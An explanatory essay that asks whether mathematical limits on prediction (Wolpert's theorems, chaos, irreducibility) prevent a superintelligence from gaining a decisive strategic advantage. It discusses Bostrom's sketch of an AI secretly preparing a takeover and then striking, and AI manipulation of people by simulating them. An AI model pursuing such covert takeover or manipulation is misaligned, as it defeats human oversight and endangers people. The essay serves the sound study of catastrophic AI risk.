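# Do limits on complete prediction prevent a superintelligence from gaining a decisive strategic advantage?

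## What complete prediction and decisive strategic advantage mean

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work but remains subject to physical law. A central dispute about catastrophic risk from AI is whether such a system could take control of the world against everyone else's resistance. Part of the dispute is about prediction, because taking control would presumably require planning, and planning requires prediction. Several theorems show that no predictor inside a world can correctly predict everything about that world. Some writers conclude that a superintelligence could not plan far enough ahead to overpower everyone else. Others reply that it would need to predict only what is relevant to its goal, and that its opponents cannot predict everything either.

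Whether limits on prediction prevent a decisive strategic advantage affects how seriously to take the worst outcomes. The essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* reconstructs the best-known case for catastrophic AI risk as a list of premises. The second premise is that some superintelligent agent would probably gain a "decisive strategic advantage". If limits on prediction refuted that premise, catastrophe could not happen this way, whatever the AI's goals were. If they do not, anyone reassured by the theorems about those limits would be too careless about the risk.

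In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use the term "strategic monopoly" for something close to a decisive strategic advantage, an AI-enabled lead that overturns nuclear deterrence and leaves rivals subject to one state's will. They warn that merely pursuing such a lead could tempt other states into sabotage or attacks on data centres. A mistaken belief that the lead is attainable could therefore do harm.

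### Decisive strategic advantage

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it in the 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a lead in technology and other resources sufficient "to achieve complete world domination". The standard is relative. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might be inadequate today. It adds that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction, since the dominant party may have to withstand both present and future attacks. An AI that wrecked civilisation and perished with it would never have held a decisive strategic advantage.

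The definition of a decisive strategic advantage does not include foresight. In Bostrom's account, the lead comes mainly from speed. If an AI project goes from human-level to far superhuman ability within days or weeks, it will probably finish before any competitor has begun. Bostrom discusses planning when he asks how the AI would turn ability into control. He lists six "superpowers" that would matter, one of which is strategizing. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of that chapter, describes the purpose of strategizing as achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition, and forecasting is one of the skills it includes. In Bostrom's illustrative takeover, the AI uses this power to form a robust long-term plan, prepares in secret, and acts openly only once it no longer needs secrecy.

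Some of the other superpowers also involve prediction. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique of Bostrom, Benthall (2015) observes that hacking involves predicting computer networks and social manipulation involves predicting people. If prediction has a hard limit, several of the abilities that make a takeover seem possible might have one too.

### The lamp that does the opposite

Complete prediction means having guaranteed correct answers to every question about the world's future. The classic example is an intelligence that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814, which knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could calculate the whole future from them. Laplace did not say whether this intelligence was part of the world it predicted. Any AI would be an embedded predictor, which means that it belongs to the world it predicts and has to foresee its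 own states and outputs along with everything else.

The simplest case in which an embedded predictor must fail involves a machine and a lamp. At one minute to noon, the machine has to announce whether the lamp will be lit at noon by setting a switch to "on" or "off". An electrician has wired the switch to the lamp so that the lamp stays dark if the machine announces "on" and lights if it announces "off".

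*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) reduces the problem to three equations. P is the announced prediction and A is the state of the lamp, with 1 for on and 0 for off. A correct prediction requires P = A. The lamp is wired to do the opposite of what is announced, so A = not-P. Together these give P = not-P, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies.

The setup is ordinary and deterministic. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, uses a box with a red and a green light, and notes that a short deterministic computer program could do the same job. Even a machine with unlimited time, computing power and information about the past will still fail if its prediction reaches the device before the device acts.

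The machine can still know what will happen. Suppose it announces "off" by default whenever no announcement would be correct. It can then work out that it will announce "off" and that the lamp will light. But it cannot announce that the lamp will light, because that announcement would change the outcome. A hidden prediction avoids this problem unless the other party can work it out independently, as the other party does in a version of the puzzle that the philosopher Michael Scriven built in 1965. An observer outside the universe avoids the problem altogether, as Rummens and Cuypers explain, because that observer's prediction is not a physical event and no wire can lead from it to the lamp.

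Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, thinks the lamp proves very little, because one obviously cannot make a prediction while acting so as to falsify it. That is a fair description of the mechanism, but the lamp still refutes complete prediction, which requires a correct answer to every question. It does not show that any other question lacks a correct answer. If the electrician rewires the lamp to follow the switch, either announcement comes true.

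Computer science has a close parallel in the halting problem, the task of determining whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program, and the proof uses a program that does the opposite of whatever a supposed predictor predicts. Many programs obviously stop, however, and *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) stresses that such limits rule out guarantees across all inputs but do not make every individual case unsolvable.

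### Embedding, chaos and computational irreducibility

Writers on the limits of AI often run the lamp's problem together with two others that have different causes and different remedies.

The first limit is embedding, which means that the predictor is part of the world, so its outputs can help cause the events it predicts. *Facing Complexity* (2011) describes another form of this problem, in which a complete model of the universe would have to include a model of itself, which would have to include a model of that model, without end. The theorems in Wolpert's *Physical limits of inference* (2007) concern this limit and hold even in a universe without chaos or quantum randomness.

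In a chaotic system, tiny differences in starting conditions grow into large differences in outcome. If an initial error e grows exponentially at rate r, it reaches e × exp(rt) after time t. The forecast becomes useless once the error exceeds some tolerable level E, so it is usable for a time of ln(E/e)/r. Because this time depends on the logarithm of the initial error, better measurement extends it only slightly. If errors double every day, measuring ten times more precisely adds only about 3.3 days, and measuring a thousand times more precisely adds about ten. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives the weather as the standard example and says that after roughly ten days, detailed simulations do worse than a guess from the local historical climate. This is the prediction horizon, the time beyond which a forecast is no better than a simple base rate. In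 some chaotic systems, though not all, the statistics remain predictable long after the particular course becomes unpredictable.

A process is computationally irreducible if no method finds its outcome with much less work than running it step by step. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) takes its main examples from cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that all update by a fixed rule at each tick. To learn the state of an irreducible automaton after a million ticks, one has to compute essentially all million. The scientist Stephen Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that most systems are irreducible. The amount of computation is an obstacle to predicting such systems even when the starting conditions are known exactly and the rule is trivial.

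Each limit has a different remedy, if it has one. Better instruments extend how far ahead a chaotic system can be predicted, but only slowly. A faster computer can run an irreducible process ahead of the original if it has the rule and the starting state. Neither helps predict the machine with the lamp, even though the predictor has to look only a minute ahead and choose between two outcomes. Dorst argues in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that measurement error doesn't explain the paradox, because one can always build the device to operate well within the predictor's horizon, and the announcement will still be wrong. Keeping the announcement secret solves the problem of the lamp but doesn't help predict the weather.

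The impossibility theorems concern embedding, but most writing on AI risk that appeals to unpredictability relies instead on chaos or irreducibility. Heninger and Johnson argue from chaos, and *Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) combines chaos with the incompleteness of formal systems, the fact that a consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. The embedding results are certain and apply to every possible machine, but they may exclude only a few peculiar questions. Chaos affects many questions that people care about, but how much it affects them depends on the system and on how far ahead one needs to see. An argument therefore cannot combine the certainty of the embedding results with the breadth of chaos.

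### The argument in premises

With these terms in place, the argument against a takeover by planning is short:

1. Complete prediction is impossible for any predictor that is part of the world.
2. A plan for gaining a decisive strategic advantage needs something close to complete prediction.
3. Therefore a superintelligence's plans for gaining a decisive strategic advantage will fail.

Premise 1 rules out complete prediction, but premise 2 requires only nearly complete prediction. A machine that failed only on the lamp would still meet that requirement. The argument therefore needs a stronger first premise, that even nearly complete prediction is impossible, which the lamp example alone doesn't show.

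Rummens and Cuypers suspect that the problem extends well beyond such devices, because every prediction is a physical event with some effect on its surroundings. But they also explain that astronomers succeed because their calculations have a negligible effect on Jupiter's orbit. A takeover would fall somewhere between the lamp and Jupiter. The people whose behaviour the AI had to predict would be more like the lamp, because they would react to what they saw the AI do, but unlike the lamp they would not receive its private forecasts.

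Both replies accept premise 1 as written and dispute premise 2, on different grounds. According to one, a plan doesn't need so much coverage. It may need only goal-relevant prediction, meaning prediction of the facts on which its success depends, and for some of those facts a probability somewhat better than chance may be enough. The lamp illustrates this if the machine's goal is to light it rather than to announce its state correctly. The machine sets the switch to "off" and the lamp lights, so the prediction is wrong but the machine achieves its goal. The example favors the reply, since the machine knows the wiring and the wiring never changes, whereas human opponents behave less regularly. Still, it shows that success at prediction is different from success at a goal, while premise 2 treats them as nearly the same.

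The other reply is that the standard is relative. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead over opponents, so what matters is how much better one party predicts than its rivals. If the need for complete prediction ruled out gaining such an advantage, the same argument would show that nobody can plan a defence against a takeover. However, an attacker who has to overcome all opposition may need to foresee a great deal, while a defender may need only one countermeasure that the attacker failed to anticipate. The reply therefore removes the demand for near-complete prediction without showing that a modest lead in foresight would be enough.

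Neither reply depends on an all-powerful AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, states that progress far beyond human level would not make an AI omnipotent. The disagreement is about how far short of omnipotence an AI could fall and still gain a decisive strategic advantage.

The plausibility of premise 2 also depends on the kind of plan. In an open-loop plan, the planner fixes the steps in advance and carries them out without correction. In a closed-loop plan, it revises the plan at each step in light of what has happened. Premise 2 is most plausible for a long open-loop plan, in which an early error spoils everything that follows. A closed-loop planner can notice the error and change course, so it may need to predict only as far as its next chance to do so. But some steps can't be corrected. In Bostrom's takeover sketch, the overt phase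 may begin with a sudden strike against humanity, which an AI could not take back if it had misjudged the response. The planner has to get the relevant predictions right before taking such a step, even if it could revise the plan freely until then.

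## What the impossibility theorems prove

The argument against a takeover by planning depends on the premise that even nearly complete prediction is impossible, and the lamp alone does not establish it. The most general theorems come from three papers by David Wolpert. The first, *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems* (2000), shows that nobody can build a computer that is certain to predict every physical system before the predicted events occur. Wolpert describes this as a limit on "processing information faster than the universe does". The theorem excludes only a machine that could do this for any system and never be wrong, so computers can still forecast particular events, such as eclipses.

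The same paper contains a counting argument. Suppose two computers each output a question together with an answer, and we want to be able to ask each computer every yes/no question about the other's output. If the second computer has n possible outputs, there are 2^n such questions about it, and the first must be able to handle them all. The second can handle at most n questions, because each of its outputs includes only one. Since 2^n is always more than n, the first must handle more questions than the second. By the same reasoning, the second must handle more than the first. Both cannot be true, so at least one of the computers cannot be asked every yes/no question about the other's output.

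### Setup, conclusion and weak inference

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert reached the main result with a simpler framework. He started with all the histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow, where a history covers every place and moment. Any fact about the world is then a function of the history. For example, the temperature in Paris at noon tomorrow has different values in different histories. The predictor is part of the world, so facts about it are also functions of the history.

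Wolpert keeps only two of those facts. The setup function, X, describes how someone has prepared the device, including its program, its data and the question it has to answer. The conclusion function, Y, gives the device's final answer, +1 for yes and −1 for no. An inference device is the pair (X, Y), and the only requirement is that Y is yes in at least one history and no in at least one other.

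Now suppose the device has to find some quantity. For each value the quantity might have, we ask the device whether the quantity has that value, yes or no. The device weakly infers the quantity if, for each of these questions, there is some setup with which it answers correctly in every history where it has that setup.

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives an example with only three possible histories. If the quantity is the state of the sky at noon, it looks like this:

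| History | Setup | Conclusion | Sky at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | cloudy |
| b | 2 | no | cloudy |
| c | 1 | no | clear |

Setup 1 is for asking whether the sky will be cloudy. With it, the device outputs "yes" in history a and "no" in history c, and both answers are correct. Setup 2 is for asking whether the sky will be clear. Only history b has that setup, and the device outputs "no" there. The sky in b is cloudy, so that answer is also correct. The device therefore weakly infers the state of the sky.

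The definition deliberately allows the second answer, even though the device forecasts nothing and has setup 2 only when the sky is cloudy. A device gets credit for a correct answer even if it is right by accident, answers after the event, or doesn't register which question it faced. These loose rules make the impossibility results stronger, because anything no device can do under them is also impossible under stricter rules.

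For the same reason, the positive results are weak. Wolpert proves that for every quantity with at least three possible values, there is a device that infers it. But the device in the proof has a separate setup for every possible history and outputs "yes" in exactly one of them. Nothing in the proof suggests that anyone could build it. The 2017 paper also defines a stricter notion, "physical knowledge", which requires that the device sometimes answer "yes" and sometimes "no" when asked about the actual situation. The impossibility results also hold for physical knowledge.

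### The question each device gets wrong

Let the quantity be the device's own conclusion. It has two values, so there are two questions. Either answer to "Is your conclusion yes?" is correct, but the device cannot correctly answer "Is your conclusion no?" If it concludes "yes", its conclusion is not "no", so it is wrong. If it concludes "no", its conclusion is "no", so the correct answer was "yes". A correct answer would need Y = −Y, which neither +1 nor −1 satisfies. Changing the setup doesn't help, because X does not appear in the equation. Every device therefore has at least one quantity that it cannot infer.

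Wolpert shows that the contradiction from the lamp example can arise without any wiring, even when the device is asked about the future of the universe instead of about itself. His argument assumes that the universe is deterministic, that different states never merge into one, and that the device displays its answer at 11:00. H is the set of noon states that follow, under the laws of physics, from all the 11:00 states in which the display reads "yes". Some time before 11:00, the device is asked whether the universe at noon will be outside H. If the display reads "yes", the universe will be in H at noon, so the answer is wrong. If it reads "no", the universe will be outside H, so the answer is wrong again. This happens even if the device's program contains the correct answer.

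Whether the universe is in H at noon depends entirely on what the display read an hour earlier, although by noon the information about that reading may be spread over the positions of a vast number of particles. It's hard to think of a plan that would depend on whether the universe is in H.

The proof doesn't depend on how the device gets from its setup to its conclusion, so it needs neither chaos nor quantum theory. It holds even if the universe is finite and the device can solve problems that no ordinary computer can, such as the halting problem. Wolpert points out that the "computer" could include human beings. Adding more machines doesn't help either, because Wolpert counts them all as one device, which has an unanswerable question of its own. The same applies if Laplace's intelligence has a partner to handle the questions that defeat it and an overseer to choose between the two.

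The theorem is narrower than some older arguments. Donald MacKay claimed in 1960 that a prediction about a person's future cannot account for how learning the prediction will affect that person. Wolpert replies that well-established engineering, such as adaptive control theory and Bellman's equations, refutes this. Bellman's equations find the best action now by assuming that the planner will also act well at each later step, so the calculation already includes the planner's future reactions. Self-reference is therefore a problem only when a question makes the right answer differ from whatever answer the device gives.

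The definition of inference does not refer to time, so the theorem applies to observation and memory as well as prediction. It rules out infallible general-purpose measuring instruments and infallible general-purpose memories. People plan successfully with fallible instruments and memories, which is a good reason not to read too much into the result. Anyone who uses the theorem to argue that long-range plans must fail has to explain why it would make prediction too unreliable for planning, but not memory.

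### Two devices that try to infer each other

The troublesome question has so far been one constructed to defeat a particular device. Wolpert's Theorem 1 concerns what somebody else will conclude, which a strategist might really want to know.

Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Roughly, setting up one device does not restrict how anyone can set up the other. By Theorem 1, two distinguishable devices cannot both weakly infer each other.

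Wolpert illustrates the proof with two people. We ask Bob whether Alice is thinking "yes", and we ask Alice whether Bob is *not* thinking "yes". Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ. Because the setups are independent, there is some possible history in which we ask both questions together, and in that history either Bob or Alice must be wrong.

The independence matters because, if an organiser always gave Alice and Bob the same question, either "Does the other say yes?" or "Does the other say no?", they could both be right every time. They would give the same answer to the first question and different answers to the second.

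The theorem does allow one of the two devices to infer the other. Wolpert's example is a grid with a purple particle and a yellow particle at each location, each pointing up or down. Setting up the purple device means choosing a row, and its conclusion is the direction of the purple particle. Setting up the yellow device means choosing a column, and its conclusion is the direction of the yellow particle. Suppose the two particles point the same way everywhere in row 1 and opposite ways everywhere in row 2. The purple device can then reliably answer both questions about the yellow one, using row 1 for "Is yellow up?" and row 2 for "Is yellow down?". The yellow device cannot guarantee an answer to either question about the purple one, because every column crosses both rows, and the yellow particle matches the purple one in row 1 but differs from it in row 2.

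A superintelligence and its rivals each face at least one question they cannot answer, but the limits need not affect them equally. Wolpert shows that in any group of mutually distinguishable devices, at most one can infer all the others. If one does, and no two devices in the group always give equivalent conclusions, each of the others must fail to infer at least three different yes/no quantities. The theorem is therefore consistent with an AI that could predict all its opponents but that none of them could predict.

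The theorem doesn't favour the more intelligent party either. Neither device in the grid is cleverer than the other, and the purple one succeeds only because of the way the particles happen to point. Which party can infer the other depends on the physical correlations between them and who can exploit those correlations. Three devices can even infer each other in a circle, with the first inferring the second, the second inferring the third and the third inferring the first. Wolpert proves that this is possible when each pair is distinguishable, but not when all three setups can vary freely together.

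### The "monotheism theorem"

Theorem 3 concerns a more demanding ability that Wolpert calls strong inference. One device strongly infers another if it can force the other into any setup and, at the same time, correctly answer either question about the other's resulting conclusion. This resembles one computer emulating another on every input. No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable.

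Suppose two devices could strongly infer each other. Then the second has a setup in which its conclusion is always the opposite of the first's. But the first can force the second into that setup while guaranteeing that their conclusions agree, so the conclusions would have to both agree and disagree, which is impossible.

Wolpert defines a universal device as one that strongly infers every other device in its world and weakly infers every other quantity under consideration. A world can therefore contain at most one universal device. Wolpert calls this result, combined with Theorem 1, the "monotheism theorem", a name he describes as "somewhat tongue in cheek".

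The theorem does not show that a superintelligence, or anything else, could be the one universal device it allows, though its name might suggest this. A companion result makes it unlikely that a machine could be. A physical device at one moment counts as a copy of the same device at another moment, and a universal device that has copies must have infinitely many possible setups. A finite machine could therefore never be universal, and an infinite one could be universal only for a single moment. Even then, it might be able to infer each of its rivals separately but not their joint conclusions. But a decisive strategic advantage does not require anything close to universality, so these limits do little to rule one out.

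### Whether control avoids the problem

One objection is that a powerful AI would not have to predict events it could bring about, so the limits on prediction may not matter.

Wolpert extends the theory from inference to control. A device controls a quantity if, for any yes/no question about that quantity, it can force either answer while its own conclusion correctly reports the result. A device that controls a quantity therefore also infers it, so the impossibility results for inference also apply to control. No device can control its own conclusion, and no two distinguishable devices can control each other's conclusions. Wolpert had already concluded in the 2000 paper that an infallible general-purpose control device is impossible.

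A device has semi-control, which is weaker than control, if it can force the quantity to take any value, whether or not its conclusion reports that value. The machine with the lamp has semi-control if we count its announcement, which is always wrong, as its conclusion. Wolpert thinks semi-control falls short of what we ordinarily mean by control, because a device might have a setup that forces some outcome without "knowing" that it does.

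This is a fair complaint, but it depends on which part of the machine we treat as its conclusion. Suppose the machine also keeps a private record of what the lamp will do. If we count that record as its conclusion, the same machine controls the lamp in the full sense. The theorem then applies to the record instead, and the machine will be unable to answer "Is the answer in your record no?", but that wouldn't matter to someone who only wanted the lamp lit.

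The ban on mutual control also doesn't extend to semi-control. Alice's setup could determine what Bob concludes while Bob's setup determines what Alice concludes, without contradiction. But two distinguishable parties cannot both semi-control the same third thing. If Alice had a setup that guaranteed one outcome and Bob had a setup that guaranteed a different one, some possible history would contain both setups and therefore both outcomes, which is impossible. So if the third thing is who ends up governing the world, at most one of two independent parties can have a guaranteed way to choose the outcome. The theorems don't prevent one party from having it.

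### When certainty gives way to probability

All of these results concern guarantees. To handle predictors that are good but fallible, Wolpert adds probabilities and defines a score called covariance accuracy. For each yes/no question, he takes the setup that gives the best results and calculates the expected value of the answer, counting +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. He then averages these values over the questions. A device that answers a question correctly with probability p scores p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on that question. A score of 1 means the device is always right, and 0 means it does no better than a coin toss.

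Proposition 6 applies this to two devices that try to infer each other's conclusions. If each device has only two setups, each occurring half the time, and the two devices' setups are statistically independent, then the product of their accuracies is at most 1/4.

Both devices can reach an accuracy of 1/2. Suppose the setups are A and B, and Alice and Bob reach the same conclusion when both have setup A and opposite conclusions otherwise. Alice answers "Does Bob conclude no?" correctly when her conclusion differs from his. Setup B guarantees this, so she scores 1. She answers "Does Bob conclude yes?" correctly when their conclusions match. This happens half the time with setup A, which scores 0, and never with setup B. Her accuracy is the average of 1 and 0, which is 1/2. Bob's is the same by symmetry, so the product is 1/4. An accuracy of 1/2 here means that each is right 75% of the time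 on average, every time on one question and half the time on the other.

The quantities in Wolpert's proof also give a simpler trade-off. Let a be the probability of agreement when both have setup A, minus the probability when both have setup B. Let b be the probability of agreement when Alice has A and Bob has B, minus the probability when Alice has B and Bob has A. Alice's accuracy is |a + b|/2 and Bob's is |a − b|/2. These add up to the larger of |a| and |b|, which cannot exceed 1. So if Alice's accuracy is 0.8, Bob's is at most 0.2, and if Alice infers Bob perfectly, Bob can do no better than chance. The purple and yellow grid shows the same trade-off for guarantees instead of probabilities.

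However, the limit of 1/4 depends heavily on the assumption that each setup is as unpredictable as a coin toss. In 2017 Wolpert showed that two distinguishable devices can each infer the other with an accuracy as close to 1 as one likes, provided that the setups are not statistically independent. The rule that Alice and Bob agree only when both have setup A is enough to show how the limit loosens. Only the frequency of the setups changes:

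| Frequency of the setups | Both A (agree) | One A, one B (differ) | Both B (differ) | Accuracy of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, independent | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.50 |
| Each has A 90% of the time, independent | 81% | 18% | 1% | 0.90 |
| Wolpert's non-independent case, with one choice of numbers | 94% | 4% | 2% | 0.98 |

In the last row, each device averages about 99% accuracy. Every combination of setups is still possible, so Theorem 1 still holds and neither device is guaranteed to be correct. But the contradiction arises only when one device needs the conclusions to match and the other needs them to differ. If that rarely happens, it lowers accuracy very little, and Wolpert says the theorem becomes "barely true".

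Relaxing certainty can also remove an ability that the exact theory guarantees. If one device strongly infers another, and the second infers some quantity perfectly, then the first infers that quantity too. But Wolpert constructs a case in which the second device is almost perfect and the first, which can still emulate it, has an accuracy of zero, because the setups that allow the emulation select only the rare histories in which the second device does badly. Exact theorems are therefore a poor guide to what nearly reliable predictors can do, whichever side one is arguing.

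### What the theorems leave open

Wolpert writes that the limits are unavoidable but "often they are not relevant", because we usually care whether a device can infer a particular set of quantities, not every quantity. A device that can never infer its own conclusion might still infer everything its owner wants to know.

The theorems therefore don't provide the stronger premise that the argument against a takeover needs. They prove that any device fails on at least one question, and that a device fails on at least three if a distinguishable rival with a different conclusion can infer it. They don't establish what share of questions a device fails on, or that the failures include the questions that matter to a plan. Theorem 1 and Proposition 6 are the most relevant to strategy, because an opponent's conclusions often matter. But they apply to two parties that are each trying to infer what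 the other will conclude. They don't limit how well an AI could predict whether a piece of software has a flaw or how many chips a rival can manufacture.

### Whether a predictor can know its own horizon

A planner also needs to know how far to trust its own forecasts. Wolpert proves that for every device, there is a second device whose answers the first cannot reliably mark as right or wrong. The second device keeps track of the question it is answering.

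In *Dual Computational Horizons* (December 2025), Abhisek Ganguly makes a related claim about an agent in a deterministic but chaotic environment. The agent consists of a reasoner, a predictor and an internal model of the world that includes a partial description of the agent itself. Its prediction horizon is the longest time for which its predictions stay within a fixed tolerance, whatever the starting state. Ganguly argues that a consistent reasoner cannot compute this horizon for arbitrary chaotic environments.

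The paper offers a proof sketch with three strands:

- To find its horizon, the reasoner would have to decide for every length of time whether the predictions stay within the tolerance. Ganguly relates this to the halting problem.
- In a chaotic system, a simulated path may closely follow a real path that began from a slightly different starting point. A realistic-looking simulation therefore doesn't confirm that the forecast is right for the actual starting point.
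- By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system that can express arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Ganguly takes this to mean that the reasoner may be unable to certify its own predictor.

Ganguly does not claim any new result about incompleteness or chaos, so anything new must come from combining them. The sketched argument doesn't quite establish its conclusion. Deriving it from the halting problem would require showing that an agent able to compute its horizon could also decide whether any given program stops. Ganguly asserts a connection but doesn't show this. The step from Gödel's theorem has a similar gap, since "my forecasts will stay within tolerance" is not a statement about logical consistency.

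The paper's formula also makes the problem look easier than it does in the sketch. It is the usual logarithmic formula for how long a forecast of a chaotic system stays usable, apart from a constant that depends on the system. An agent that knows the numbers in the formula doesn't have to check every length of time, because the error is certain to exceed the tolerance after the time the formula gives.

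The general claim may well be true anyway. An agent in an arbitrary environment would not know how fast errors grow, and the environment might contain a computer whose behaviour is undecidable. But that would only rule out a single method that works in every environment. Weather forecasters know without a proof roughly how far ahead their forecasts are useful, because they have compared many of them with the weather that followed. Ganguly likewise sees the result as a reason to validate advanced systems statistically or from outside. An AI could check its own record in the same way for anything it forecasts often. It would have much more trouble with something nobody has tried, such as a sudden strike against all its opponents at once, because it would have no record of similar forecasts to check.

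## The argument that limits on prediction weaken long-range plans

Most writers who think unpredictability would restrain a superintelligence claim that extra intelligence helps less as a plan reaches further ahead, not that every long plan must fail. Far enough ahead, they argue, a superintelligence would plan hardly better than a capable person. An AI might then excel at short-term tasks and still have no long-range strategy that its opponents couldn't match. The argument requires that little is predictable beyond a short horizon and that humans already exploit most of what is predictable, but it doesn't require a proof that nearly complete prediction is impossible.

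### Chaos on a pinball table

Heninger and Johnson, who argue from chaos, look for tasks that a superintelligence with unlimited memory and computing power still couldn't do well. Their *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) compares three games. Nearly everyone learns as a child to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, so more intelligence doesn't help. In chess, there was plenty of room to improve on human play, and the best machines have beaten the best humans since 1997. In pinball, nobody can plan the next shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times first, and Heninger and Johnson argue that a superintelligence couldn't either.

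AI Impacts, the research group behind this work, supports the claim with a calculation for a simplified table. Three disks of radius R stand in a triangle, with a gap of at least L between any two. The ball moves without friction at constant speed, and the player wants to keep it bouncing among the disks for as long as possible.

Suppose the ball's path is off by a small distance d. Because the disk is curved, the ball hits it where the surface is angled differently by at least d/R, where R is the disk's radius. The bounce doubles this difference, so the ball leaves in a direction that is wrong by at least 2d/R. After crossing a gap of length L to the next disk, it is off by at least 2Ld/R. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least 2L/R, which is five for disks of radius 2 cm and gaps of 5 cm.

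An error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. This is more than the radius of a disk, so if one path leads to the centre of a disk, a path that began an atom's width away misses it.

The same formula gives the value of better aim:

| Initial error | Bounces until the error exceeds a disk's radius |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| 0.1 millimetres | 4 |
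| 1 micrometre | 7 |
| 1 atom (0.1 nanometres) | 12 |

Predicting ten more bounces requires aiming the ball ten million times more precisely. AI Impacts says Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out precision finer than an atom's width, which is too strict for something as heavy as a steel ball. The principle alone would allow predictions roughly ten bounces further ahead. But the ball and disks are made of jostling atoms, which also limit precision, and even perfect engineering would only raise the limit from about 12 bounces to the low twenties.

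The calculation shows that some tasks have a performance limit that no amount of thought can raise, but it doesn't show that humans have already reached that limit. AI Impacts grants that a superintelligence with better cameras and machining might predict where the ball will be after eight bounces better than people can. If a contest depended on the eighth bounce, the better predictor would win, even though neither player could predict the thirtieth. AI Impacts also concedes that professional pinball players do far better than chance, mostly by keeping the ball away from the chaotic parts of the table.

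### What the chaos argument refutes

Heninger and Johnson direct the argument at a kind of story in which an AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes the tone in which its listener speaks to the next person. This starts a chain of events that no human could understand and that ends with nanofactories killing everyone. They call this ridiculous, because somewhere along the chain the outcome will depend on a chaotic system. They are right about the story, but they add that few people's views depend on it and that they have only heard it, never found it in writing.

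A more general version of the argument rules out too much. It holds that planners can accomplish little because planning requires prediction, chaos is common, and nobody can predict chaotic systems for long. That reasoning isn't specific to AI, so it would apply equally to the people who successfully planned the Moon landings or built companies that operate on every continent.

A defender who wants to exempt humans from this argument has to add that people have already found nearly all the regularities that long plans can rely on. Chaos theory doesn't imply this, and the history of science counts against it. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology, although the atmosphere was just as chaotic then. The defender also has to explain why a superintelligence couldn't find new regularities if science can go on finding them.

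Heninger and Johnson also argue that chaos may limit how well an AI can predict people. Individual neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and errors in predicting them typically grow large in less than a second. Even the most accurate copy of a brain that physics allows might therefore soon diverge from the original. This would defeat one method of manipulation, in which an AI simulates someone, tries thousands of messages on the simulation and sends whichever works best.

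The conclusion is much weaker for other methods. AI Impacts acknowledges that some human behaviour is plainly predictable, perhaps because the relevant parts of the brain aren't chaotic or because their chaos has stable statistics. For example, a seller can predict that a discount will increase sales without simulating customers' neurons. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, points out that even simple statistical tools could infer people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends could. Heninger and Johnson suggest comparing their view with the most effective brainwashing by humans, but say they haven't done so. How far a superintelligence could surpass human persuaders is therefore still an empirical question that can't be settled by showing that neurons are chaotic.

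### Leaders, engineers and the length of the horizon

In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman accepted that AI may far surpass humans at engineering, hacking and much of science, but doubted that it would have a comparable advantage at setting strategy over years.

The argument is that forecasting skill adds the most value at middle distances into the future. A sophisticated forecaster beats a simple rule in the near term, and good forecasts require more skill and data the further ahead they look. But in a chaotic world with many interacting people, even the best forecaster can't beat a simple rule beyond some point, and following such a rule takes only modest ability.

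Barak and Edelman also distinguish tasks by whether people can judge the result before using it. Engineers can test a bridge design or a piece of software before relying on it, but no one can judge a company's ten-year strategy with confidence until it has been carried out. They expect AI to be strongest at tasks whose results can be tested first, partly because those tasks supply the feedback that training needs.

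Barak and Edelman conclude that the usual comparison between humans and AI is wrong, because in a struggle for control, a long-term AI planner would face humans with their own powerful AI engineers and advisers, which are limited to short-term tasks. They imagine two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive and an AI staff. They think the first firm would have little advantage, if any.

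Barak and Edelman's main evidence comes from Sweden, where the army tested the cognitive ability of young men who later entered various occupations. Doctors, lawyers, judges and economists had higher average scores than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They think the second group has longer horizons, and note that this group also earns more. They argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders should come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean, but leaders don't.

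This inference is doubtful because voters and company boards also select for other traits. AI Impacts gives charisma as an example. Suppose success depends equally on four independent traits, including intelligence, and leaders are the top 0.1% in the total. Their average intelligence would be only about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, even though another point of intelligence would help a leader as much as another point of any other trait. We would therefore expect leaders to score well below the top 0.1% in intelligence even if it mattered a great deal. Neither this model nor the Swedish averages show whether leaders gain less from intelligence than doctors do.

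Some evidence suggests that greater ability continues to help even at the top of the human range. Sotala describes a long-running American study of young people roughly in the top 1% of ability. Of those in the highest quarter, 32% earned doctorates and 7.5% obtained patents, compared with 20% and 3.8% in the lowest quarter. However, Barak and Edelman expect intelligence to help with work like research and invention, so these figures don't settle the question about leaders. Neither dataset includes anyone far beyond human ability.

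### Whether growth escapes the horizon

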